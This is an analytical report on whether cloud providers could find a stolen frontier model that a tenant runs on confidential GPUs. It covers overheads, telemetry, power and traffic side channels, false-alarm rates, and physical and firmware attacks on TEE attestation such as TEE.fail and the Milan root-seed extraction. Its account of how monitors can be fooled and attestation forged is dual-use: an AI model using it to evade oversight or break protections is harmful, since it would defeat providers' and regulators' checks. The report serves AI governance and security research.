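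The machine handled 45–70% more requests without confidential mode. With a 40-second deadline, it finished about half of the requests in time in confidential mode and 70% in ordinary mode. With an 80-second deadline, it finished more than 90% in time in both modes. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the encryption and decryption involved in loading the models.

A tenant who runs a single model loads it only once. At the 4 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA measured on early H100 systems, the assumed 1,000 gigabytes would take about four minutes if the GPUs took turns, or half a minute if all eight loaded their shares at once. After that, the text going in and out is very little data.

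The CVM must send the GPU commands at every step, and encrypting them adds a small delay each time. NVIDIA says this delay often slows inference more than the reduced bandwidth does. If the delay were one millisecond per step, a small model that needs two milliseconds per token would take 50% longer, but a large one that needs 20 milliseconds would take only 5% longer. Handling many requests in the same step also spreads the delay over more tokens.

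*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on one H200, comparing a CVM in confidential mode with an ordinary virtual machine. With one request at a time, the overhead in throughput (tokens per second) was 62.8%, and the gap between tokens grew by 73.9%. With 64 requests at a time, these overheads fell to 35.0% and 35.2%. The overhead in the wait for the first token fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as the prompt grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

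If the gap between tokens grows by 35%, throughput should fall by about 26%, so the 35.0% figure may be relative to the slower system and overstate the share of output lost. The negligible overhead reported in the paper is for the extra layer of protection it adds on top of the CVM, and doesn't include the substantial overhead of confidential mode itself in the same tests.

The best evidence for large models comes from the vendor, NVIDIA, which tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a server of B300 GPUs. The weights were stored at 8 bits each. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, but all 397 gigabytes must be in memory, which is more than one B300 can hold. NVIDIA varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0–7.5%, and by about 4% on average across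 the 14 settings.

NVIDIA's figure of 98% of normal performance is somewhat flattering, since only two of the settings lost 2% or less. The company also measured the wait for the first token but left it out of the published table. It had adapted the serving software to confidential mode, for example by copying finished tokens in the background so that the GPU did not have to wait. These changes went into open-source projects, so other tenants can use them.

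The gap between the two tests probably has several causes, as they used different GPUs, software and models. There appears to be no independent measurement for a trillion-weight model on eight confidential GPUs. A loss of a few percent is reasonable to expect with well-tuned software, and perhaps a third or more without it. Either way, the slowdown is not much of a safeguard for an overseer, because even a tenant who lost half of the output could make up for it by renting a second server.

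### Who rents out confidential GPUs

Even when NVIDIA supports a feature, customers may not be able to order it. The provider has to set aside whole servers, and NVIDIA requires a license for commercial use of confidential mode, although research and trials are free.

Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs with confidential mode. Their first offerings attached one H100 to each CVM, in data centers in the United States and the Netherlands. That would be enough for the hospital but not for the assumed frontier model, because GPUs in this mode cannot exchange data directly. Specialized companies such as NEAR AI and Phala also run models on confidential hardware.

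It is harder to establish which providers rent out full eight-GPU servers with confidential mode switched on, and in which countries. The Hopper version has been available to providers since 2025, so there is no obvious technical obstacle to offering them.

Vera Rubin racks have spread quickly. By July 2026 they were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle (Mitchell, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, 2026). CoreWeave had opened them to customers by October 1 (Patrizio, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, 2026). Google planned general availability in Europe for November (ServerNews, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, 2026). Amazon made them generally available on EC2 on December 1 (Buck, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, 2026).

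These launches put the hardware on the market, but they do not show that each cloud's customers can turn on rack-scale confidential mode. A regulator would have to ask each provider whether its customers can, and in which regions.

There is also no standard limit per customer. Cloud providers usually give each account a quota for scarce GPUs and raise it on request, so a tenant who wants several servers needs the provider's approval. But 8 or 16 GPUs would hardly stand out by number alone. Buck mentions plans to add two million NVIDIA GPUs to Amazon's cloud in 2027 and 2028.

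Confidential mode also exists on chips made for China. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list the firmware that the mode requires on the H20 and the H800, two Hopper versions the company designed to comply with earlier US export limits. Chinese providers that own these chips may therefore be able to offer confidential mode, and those hosts would be outside the reach of Western regulators.

### Inference, fine-tuning and training

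Private inference with a frontier-size model is practical now if the tenant can get at least one full confidential server. NVIDIA lists running frontier models in a "sovereign environment" (one under a particular country's control) as a common use of its confidential software. One server could support a research institute or a government office. A service with millions of users would need far more hardware, and its operator would have a much harder time avoiding notice.

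Some engineering work remains, but a competent team could handle it. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list dozens of programming functions that do not work in confidential mode, so software that relies on them needs changes. Hopper's eight-GPU mode supports only NVIDIA's own library for communication between GPUs. In that mode, the tenant also has to shut down the CVM and start it again to renew the encryption keys.

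Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, takes fewer resources when the tenant leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. This needs somewhat more memory than inference. A server of B300s could fine-tune the assumed model this way at 8 bits, and the encrypted link should not slow training much because the training text is small.

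Changing all the weights, known as full fine-tuning, takes much more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the corrections it is about to make and running averages of earlier ones. For a trillion weights, that is 16,000 gigabytes, which takes 15 H200 servers or 7 B300 servers, not counting other working data. A single Vera Rubin rack could hold it. Full fine-tuning in confidential mode may therefore become practical once providers support the mode across a whole rack, but on older hardware the tenant has to connect many servers.

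Connecting servers is the main obstacle to large training runs. In an ordinary cluster, the network hardware reads data directly from a GPU's memory through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as incompatible with confidential mode. The data must instead travel from the GPU through the encrypted staging buffer to the CVM, which encrypts it again for the network, and the receiving server must reverse these steps.

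A typical training cluster gives each GPU a network connection of about 50 gigabytes per second. The speed that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200 suggests that the route through the CVM allows about 10. If each GPU had to exchange 100 gigabytes in every training step, the exchange would take 10 seconds instead of 2. The actual slowdown might be smaller, because the GPUs could calculate during part of that time and some training methods exchange less data. No one appears to have published a measurement of a large training run in confidential mode.

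Ansari's doubts are better founded for training. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and NVIDIA lists no supported confidential mode for a cluster that large. A state that tried anyway would have to rent thousands of confidential GPUs for weeks, and the provider would very likely notice.

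## What the provider can still measure and whether it reveals the model

To find one or a few servers with a stolen model among those of ordinary customers, the host has to rely on what it can still measure in confidential mode, mainly power draw, network traffic and electromagnetic emissions. Sources like these, which can reveal information without exposing the data itself, are called side channels.

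Workload classification means telling whether a machine is running training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Model identification means telling which particular model it is running. Researchers have reported accuracy above 95% for both, but under different conditions. A host looking for a stolen model needs model identification.

### Telling training from inference by power

Inference runs text through a model's layers in one direction, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much as running inference on it. During the optimizer update, the GPU mostly moves numbers to and from memory, and its power draw drops.

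In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used such differences to classify the work of a single H200 from outside. They clamped a current probe around the card's power cables and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings, 680 of them of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran ten times in inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training, which gave 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

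Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. It first separated recordings of AI work from other recordings, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, while always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

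The host owns the server, so it can attach such a probe without asking the tenant. But the study covers only one card with its own power cable. The GPUs in an eight-GPU server usually sit on a shared board, so a host might have to measure all eight together. The study doesn't show how well that would work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did not need a probe because they used nine readings that NVIDIA's management library, NVML, provides for every recent GPU: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The inference runs included DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

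Their classifier detected only whether the GPU was training a model. It classified 30-second windows with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work as training. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it was still more than 99% accurate on that GPU model.

The classifier succeeded because it followed how the readings changed over time. A simple threshold would not have worked. Rahman and Tajdari compared how much calculation workloads do for each byte they fetch from memory, and 101 of 286 inference setups fell inside the range typical of training.

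The evidence for whole buildings comes from simulation, because companies keep such measurements private. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power meter of a data center in which one large job takes up most of the load. A large training run alternates about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so its power draw rises and falls rhythmically. The paper's method tracks this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

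They also tried loads that only resembled training. They built three classifiers, all of which separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, and gave them five other loads:

- a program that carries out every step of training and then discards the result
- a computation of gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) alone
- an ordinary program loop with a similar rhythm
- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
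- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals

All three classifiers labeled each of the five as training in at least 97% of the traces. A power meter records only how the draw changes over time, and different computations can produce the same pattern. A building's meter would reveal little about a single tenant, because a server with eight GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the load of a 100-megawatt data center. A host would have to meter individual servers or racks.

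All three studies also found that deliberate disguise lowers detection, usually at some cost to whoever uses it.

### What confidential mode takes away

None of these studies reports a measurement in confidential mode. How well the results would carry over depends on where the host takes its readings.

The provider should still be able to measure power draw with a clamp on a power cable, because confidential mode encrypts data but doesn't hide power use. The pattern may shift somewhat because the GPU spends more time waiting, so the provider would need new recordings made in confidential mode before it could trust a classifier to identify the model.

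The GPU's own telemetry is much harder for the provider to get. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that when a provider assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, only the driver inside that virtual machine can access the GPU. NVML takes its readings through that driver, so the nine readings reach the tenant's software, and the host gets them only if the tenant passes them on.

Rahman and Tajdari assume an easier situation, in which the cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath, and cannot tamper with the readings. Guaranteeing untampered readings when the monitored party controls all the software would, they write, require a protected way to read the counters, a hardware signature on the results, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Today's GPUs don't offer these protections. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing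 and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use.

Confidential mode also blocks some ways of observing the GPU that don't depend on the driver. Besides the performance counters, it disables JTAG, a connection engineers use to debug chips. The server's management controller still receives general health information, which may or may not include power and temperature. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. A tenant who wanted privacy would have no reason to accept this mode, and should be able to detect it from the attestation, which covers the GPU's configuration.

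Of the nine readings, power is the easiest to replace from outside. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that the GPU reported with the reading of a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, they found

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

where the 76 watts cover the rest of the machine. The fit was fairly loose, with a typical error of 38 watts, but a wall meter clearly follows the GPU. A host can also get a rough idea of PCIe traffic by watching the staging buffer. It has no good outside substitute for the clock speeds or for how busy the GPU is. Nobody appears to have tested how accurate a classifier would be with only the readings that a host keeps.

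### Why a stolen model looks like any other

Even if a host solved these problems and classified every server correctly, it would label the thief's server "inference". It would give the same label to the hospital's server and to those of every company that offers its customers a chatbot.

The classifiers would be hard to adapt for finer distinctions, because their designers wanted them to work on any model. Gargiulo and Kulp used features that don't depend on the overall strength of the signal, and tested the classifier on models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari withheld the absolute levels of power and memory use from the stage that separates training from inference, partly to keep it from relying on the traits of particular models. A host looking for one stolen model needs the differences between models that these methods discard. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had only three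 possible outputs, but they have published their recordings, so someone could try to tell the 17 models apart from the inference traces.

Workload classification could still expose a tenant who trains a model on machines rented for something else, and it might be most of what a regulator needs to enforce a rule about training. It can also give the provider a reason to question a tenant's claims, for example if the tenant claims to be rendering films but the power trace looks like inference.

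The size of the rented machine may narrow the search more than the power trace does. A frontier-size model needs at least one whole confidential server, so the host can rule out every customer who rents only one GPU without measuring anything.

### Recognizing a model from encrypted traffic

The host could easily identify the model if it could read the traffic between the processor and the GPU. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss just by monitoring an unprotected PCIe link. Confidential mode encrypts that link, so the host must rely on indirect evidence.

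The most accurate results so far come from network traffic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) downloaded ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights and ran them on their own server. They sent each model the same 60 prompts, 100 times each, for 60,000 exchanges in all. They kept only the time, size and direction of the encrypted packets from each exchange.

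A random forest trained on part of these recordings identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the share of each model's exchanges that it classified correctly, averaged over the ten models. Random guessing would score 10%.

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the pattern of packets that carry it. The server sends each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Models split text into pieces differently, write answers of different length and structure, and run at different speeds. Across the ten models, the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds. The most informative features were those describing bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. Burst features alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all the features together in the same test.

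A host is well placed to collect such data, since every packet crosses its network even in confidential mode. But the classifier was trained on labeled examples of ten candidate models and tested only on those ten. Given traffic from any other model, it would still name one of the ten. To recognize a stolen model, the host would need recordings of that model, and it has no copy to record.

A longer list of candidates also makes the model harder to identify. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92% with 20, and a real list would have to include the thousands of open models and variants that customers run. Telling apart ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that burst sizes carry 3.02 bits. Singling out one model in a thousand would take about 10 bits, and an experiment with ten models can't show whether the traffic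 contains that much.

Conditions in the experiment were also simpler than on a real network. The observer knew where each exchange began and ended, but many businesses send all their users' traffic through one encrypted connection, which mixes the answers together. The method also relies on the model sending its answer piece by piece while a user waits, and not every use of a model works this way. Accuracy dropped when the conditions of use differed from those in the reference recordings, to 69.5% in one test.

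Traffic fingerprinting also threatens the privacy of honest customers. When the model was known, the classifiers could tell which of six kinds of task the user had set in 67% of cases, using only the packets of the answers, compared with 17% by chance. A provider that fingerprinted traffic to find stolen models would also gain the means to learn what all its other tenants do, which many of them chose confidential mode to prevent.

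### Traces in the generated text

A model's answers can contain traces of the machine that produced them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different programs and GPUs add in different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, when asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one combination of software and GPU and 56% on another.

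They built 30 such combinations, sent them prompts chosen to bring out these differences, and trained classifiers on the answers. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the classifiers identified the serving program, the attention software (which handles one central part of the calculation) and the type of GPU every time, with as few as 113 prompts. When the models chose words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, average accuracy was 76–80% for the serving program and lower for the attention software and GPU type.

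The method identifies the system around a model, and it requires an observer who already knows the model and its system prompt, can send it prompts and read the answers, and has working copies of the systems in question. A host with a private tenant meets almost none of these conditions. It can build reference systems from open-source software, but it can't send prompts to a model inside someone else's CVM or read the replies.

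If the thief opens the service to the public, however, the laboratory could sign up as a customer and query the model directly. Researchers have developed ways to identify a model from its answers, and a laboratory knows better than anyone how its own model tends to answer. The provider would identify which of its servers the service runs on.

### Electromagnetic emissions

A working GPU also gives off electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculation. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explored what a GPU's magnetic signals reveal about the network it runs. A more recent attack, ModelSpy, works from farther away. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can recover a network's complete architecture from several meters away. It identified the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy, according to Popular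 Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*.

Measuring these emissions requires physical proximity, which a host has, unlike most attackers. Confidential mode wasn't designed to suppress emissions, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what it promises to stop. In principle, a host could place an antenna beside a suspicious server and learn the number and types of layers in the model.

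This might not work well in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite autonomous driving and face recognition as examples of where neural networks matter, but a frontier language model is a very different target. It would run on eight GPUs at once, in a room where many other machines also emit signals. No published test appears to cover that case, with confidential mode on or off.

Knowing the architecture also only partly identifies a model. All the fine-tuned versions of an open model normally share one architecture, so a match would do little to show which version is running. A match could reveal more about a closed frontier model, since the exact number and width of its layers may be unique to one laboratory.

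Weights would be better evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp mention experiments that recovered weights, as well as architectures, from physical signals. A host would need only a few hundred of the model's trillion weights, because a match with the values at the same positions in the laboratory's file would be very hard to explain by chance. But nobody seems to have extracted even that many from a frontier-size model running in confidential mode.

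### Timing and test tasks

Machines that share a component can slow each other down, and the delays reveal some information. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies two tenants with separate GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs use the server's main memory, so one tenant can detect when the other's GPU is busy writing to it by timing its own reads.

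The delay depended mainly on how many different memory pages the neighbor touched, and much less on the total amount of data. Song and colleagues could estimate the length of a language model's answer from the length of each busy period, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true lengths. They could also often tell whether a model had declined a request if its refusals were short. They tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and nothing in these signals showed which model was running.

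Even this works only if the neighbor's model writes to main memory steadily, which happens when some of its work doesn't fit on the GPU. A standard production setup, whose transfers came in short bursts, gave no usable signal. The length estimates also failed on about a third of newly started models, because the method couldn't separate one answer from the next. A host could run the timing program itself, but a tenant with a frontier-size model would take all the GPUs in the server, so the host would have to measure from the processor's side. In confidential mode, data passes through the staging buffer, and the signal might be weak if the driver keeps reusing the same small stretch of memory for this.

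Monfared and colleagues take a more active approach. Their verifier sends the GPU test tasks, such as large matrix multiplications or puzzles that need a lot of memory, and times the responses. A GPU that is busy with other work responds late. Another test checks whether data is stored in the GPU's own memory. They discuss using such tests in confidential mode, among other settings, to fill gaps in what a verifier can observe. The tests indicate how heavily a GPU is in use, but not what it is doing. The monitored machine has to run them, so a private tenant would have to agree to this, perhaps as a condition of the contract.

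The table sets these methods against what a host has when the tenant is private and uses confidential mode.

| Method | What it can reveal | What the observer must have | Does the host have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Training, inference or other work | A probe or meter, and reference recordings of typical workloads | Yes, though the recordings should come from confidential mode |
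| Encrypted traffic | Which model on a fixed list | Packet times and sizes, and reference recordings of every model on the list | The packets, but no recordings of the stolen model |
| Traces in generated text | Serving software and type of GPU | Knowledge of the model, the ability to send prompts and read answers, and reference systems | No, unless the service is open to the public |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Architecture | An antenna near the GPU, and a known architecture to compare with | Physical access, but no architecture to compare with |
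| Memory timing | Activity, length of answers, rough memory use | A program that shares the server's memory | It could arrange this, but there may be no signal |
| Test tasks | How busy the GPU is | A tenant that runs the tasks | Only if the tenant agrees |

### Whether the robbed laboratory could supply a signature

Two of these methods, traffic analysis and emissions, fail mainly because the host doesn't know what to look for. The laboratory could tell it, because it has the original weights. It could run them on rented hardware, record the power and traffic, and give providers the recordings without handing over the model.

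However, the recordings describe a whole serving system. In the traffic benchmark, two models built on the same 14-billion-weight base were still easy to tell apart after one had received further training. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the model together with everything around it. This helps someone distinguish variants but makes it harder for a laboratory to recognize a stolen copy of its model, because the thief would be using different software and perhaps different GPUs, and may have altered the model.

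The laboratory could record signatures for many combinations in advance. Wimbauer and colleagues' four serving programs, six kinds of attention software and three GPUs make 72 combinations, of which 30 work. Storing the weights at three different precisions would raise the 30 to 90, and different ways of dividing the model among GPUs or different numbers of simultaneous users would add more. A large laboratory could do this, but it is unknown whether it would help. There seems to be no published test of using a signature recorded on one serving system to find the same model on another. Rahman and Tajdari's success with unfamiliar GPUs is mildly encouraging, but they were distinguishing training from other work, which is a much coarser difference.

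Any paying customer can instead record the traffic of the laboratory's public service, but the gaps between packets would reflect the laboratory's own software and large clusters as much as the model.

A signature based on the model's architecture looks more promising. To produce each piece of text, a model passes the data through all its layers in order, and the number of layers stays the same whichever program runs it. The laboratory could work out the expected pattern from its design documents, without making any recordings. But laboratories treat their architectures as trade secrets, and few would want to share them with cloud companies, some of which are competitors. They might agree to give them to a regulator or another trusted party that would do the comparison. The method also requires that the laboratory already know about the theft.

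Even a good match would show only that a server behaves as the stolen model would be expected to. Some honest customers' servers may behave the same way, and the more of them there are, the weaker the evidence from a match.

### How many alarms would be false

Imagine a provider with 10,000 rented servers, ten of which run a stolen model. It has a test that never misses the stolen model and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The 3% is close to the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for their much easier task, and perfect detection is generous. The test would produce

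- 10 true alarms
- 0.03 × 9,990 ≈ 300 false alarms

Only 10 of about 310 alarms, or 3%, would be right, although the test clears 97% of honest servers. The reason is that honest servers outnumber the others by 999 to 1. In general,

share of alarms that are true = (detection rate × stolen) ÷ (detection rate × stolen + false-alarm rate × honest)

where "stolen" and "honest" are the numbers of servers of each kind. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, always with perfect detection.

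| Servers tested | Running the stolen model | False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3% | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 10 | 3% | 6 | 10 | 64% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because a state could serve many users from one server and most providers would have no stolen model.

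The provider can reduce errors by watching for longer. It would need to do so anyway, because a classifier that judges 30 seconds at a time makes 2,880 judgments per server per day, and a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 86 false alarms a day on every honest server. Kimpson and colleagues show how to combine many short observations into one decision. In their simulation, 2,000 days without a large training run produced only three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. It is uncertain whether the same method could identify a particular model. Longer observation removes errors that come from chance, but a customer whose model really resembles the stolen one would trigger the alarm every day, just as the five loads that imitated training did in nearly every trace.

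A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two independent tests, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, would leave about 9 false alarms alongside the 10 true alarms. Power and traffic tests are unlikely to be independent, because an honest customer who serves a similar model on the same kind of machine would look similar in both.

The last row of the table shows the result if the provider first narrows its search to tenants who rent whole confidential servers and whose identity or stated business raises doubts. Suppose this leaves 200 servers, including all ten that matter. About two in three of the same imperfect test's flags would then be correct. The measurement is no better than before, and most of the improvement comes from knowing the customers.

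The provider also has to respond to each alarm. Since it cannot look inside the machine, it could only question the tenant, check the account or cut off the service. If it cut off every flagged server in the first row, it would disconnect about 300 honest customers to stop 10 thieves.

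## Breaking the protection as a means of inspection

A provider whose measurements point to a suspicious tenant still can't see what that tenant is running. But the provider owns the server and has physical access to it. Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can reach the hardware than against someone who controls only the host's software. A provider, or a state with a warrant, might therefore try to break the protection to inspect the tenant's workload.

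### Which physical attacks the makers exclude

The chip makers promise only limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD does not cover interposition (placing a device on the wires between the processor and its memory), probing the memory chips, disturbing the processor's voltage to cause errors, or opening up the chip. Intel excludes interposition too. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that both companies do cover simpler physical attacks that memory encryption defeats, such as removing the memory modules and reading them elsewhere.

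AMD's design is meant to protect against whoever runs the hypervisor, but not against whoever has physical custody of the machine. In a cloud, these are usually the same company. A tenant that hides a model from its provider is therefore relying on that provider not to attack its own hardware.

Rezabek and colleagues consider this trust reasonable because a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That may well be true of ordinary business decisions, but a court order would change the incentives.

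### Why possession of the machine matters

When a current Intel or AMD server chip encrypts a CVM's data for the memory modules, the result depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key stays the same while the virtual machine runs, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption. If a program keeps a yes-or-no value at some address, an observer of the encrypted memory will see one of two patterns there. The observer can tell whenever the value changes, and if they learn what one pattern means, they also know what the other means.

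AMD's newer chips can hide these patterns from the hypervisor. But the data still travels over wires to the memory modules, and someone with access to those wires can record it.

An older Intel design avoided the problem. SGX, a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, originally mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so repeated data looked different each time. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's server version dropped the changing value to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A frontier model needs the larger amount. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

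Deterministic encryption doesn't reveal a model's weights directly. The cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, so with one byte per weight, a block holds 16 weights and has 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possible contents, too many to list. The laboratory's copy of the model wouldn't help much either, because the provider lacks the key needed to encrypt that copy for comparison. The published attacks get around this by recovering cryptographic keys or by making the processor confuse one memory location with another.

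### What researchers have broken

Two physical attacks presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy showed how cheap it has become to break this protection. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the first, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. Their small circuit board sits between the processor and a memory module and gave them access to protected data on Intel and AMD servers, KU Leuven reports. The same team had earlier broken AMD's protection with BadRAM, which used $10 worth of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a check at startup, but Battering RAM got past the newer defenses.

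Battering RAM targets DDR4 memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon processors. Intel servers with TDX use the newer DDR5, so the published version of the attack doesn't work on them.

TEE.fail, the second attack, works on DDR5 and records memory traffic without altering it. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000, whereas an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They tested the attack on fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel's notice also covers fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

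On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key of the Intel-signed SGX program that TDX relies on to certify its attestation keys. With it, they could sign a report describing any software, on any computer, even one without a TEE. The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully trusted system, so an ordinary check would not have detected a problem. On AMD machines, they recovered a signing key from a program running inside a CVM, even though the processor was hiding the CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

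The third attack doesn't require opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They assumed full control of the host, including its firmware, which a provider has. They extracted a secret number burned into the chip, called the root seed, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. In simplified form,

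seed for firmware version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Version 20's seed, for example, is the root seed hashed 235 times. Hashing can't be undone, so someone who breaks version 20 can calculate the seeds of older versions but not of version 21. AMD meant this to keep a flaw in old firmware from affecting newer firmware. But someone with the root seed can calculate every version's seed, so Shen and Qin could forge reports even for firmware that AMD hasn't released.

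| Attack | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Access and equipment | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel servers with SGX, AMD servers with SEV-SNP; DDR4 memory | Protected data | Brief physical access; under 50 euros | Intel calls such attacks out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon (fourth and fifth generation, Xeon 6), AMD Zen 5; DDR5 memory | Intel attestation key; a program's signing key on AMD | Physical access; under $1,000 | Both call it out of scope |
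| Milan root seed | AMD Milan | Root seed for attestation keys | Control of the host's software and firmware; no special hardware | AMD sees no need for action on the seed extraction |

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that extracting the seed on Milan depended on a flaw it had already disclosed, and in May it published a security brief on how they exploited that flaw. The flaw is in permanent code, so AMD can't remove it from chips already sold.

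A provider could also look for ordinary software flaws. In recent years researchers have found several that let a malicious hypervisor interfere with a CVM, and one group showed in 2026 that a host could recover users' prompts from an Intel CVM by monitoring its memory accesses. Chipmakers can usually fix flaws in firmware. Shen and Qin note that AMD's fixes for these flaws raise the version number in the attestation, so a tenant can refuse a server that lacks them. Old flaws are therefore a poor means of inspection, except on a chip that can report a false version.

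### What the attacks mean for GPUs

None of these attacks reads a GPU's memory. A device made for a server's memory slots can't reach the memory inside an H100's package. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated a physical attack that extracts a model from a GPU in confidential mode.

TEE.fail still affects NVIDIA's protection because the GPU depends on the processor. Normally, trusted software in the CVM checks that it is connected to the GPU that signed the attestation report. A forged Intel report makes it look as if that software is running when it isn't. This let Chuang and colleagues present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, without any TEE, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

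The weights and the driver's session keys are also readable in the CVM's private memory, so someone who could reliably read that memory would probably not need to attack the GPU. Chuang and colleagues' result makes such an inspection plausible for a frontier model, but they did not try to recover weights or session keys, and their equipment could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels at a time.

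### Using an attack to inspect a tenant

An attack on the hardware could produce much better evidence than power or traffic measurements, because it might recover some of the weights themselves.

Timing is a serious problem because the provider has to prepare the server before the tenant arrives. Fitting a device between a memory module and its slot requires removing the module, which would crash a running server, and the Milan attack requires restarts. A crash or restart would end the tenant's session and destroy the readable weights. The provider could also end a suspect's session and offer a prepared server when the suspect returns, though a tenant with something to hide might not come back.

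A provider with an extracted attestation key might be able to inspect the model without reading protected memory. It could give the suspect an ordinary server and use the attestation key to forge a report that the server is in confidential mode. The suspect's key server would accept the report and send the decryption key for the weights, and the provider could then copy the whole model. The TEE.fail demonstrations suggest that this could work, but there is no public account of anyone using it to catch a thief. A state that expected such an inspection could choose its hardware and provider to make it harder.

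The equipment costs little compared with a GPU server. Skilled staff, downtime and lost customers would probably cost the provider more.

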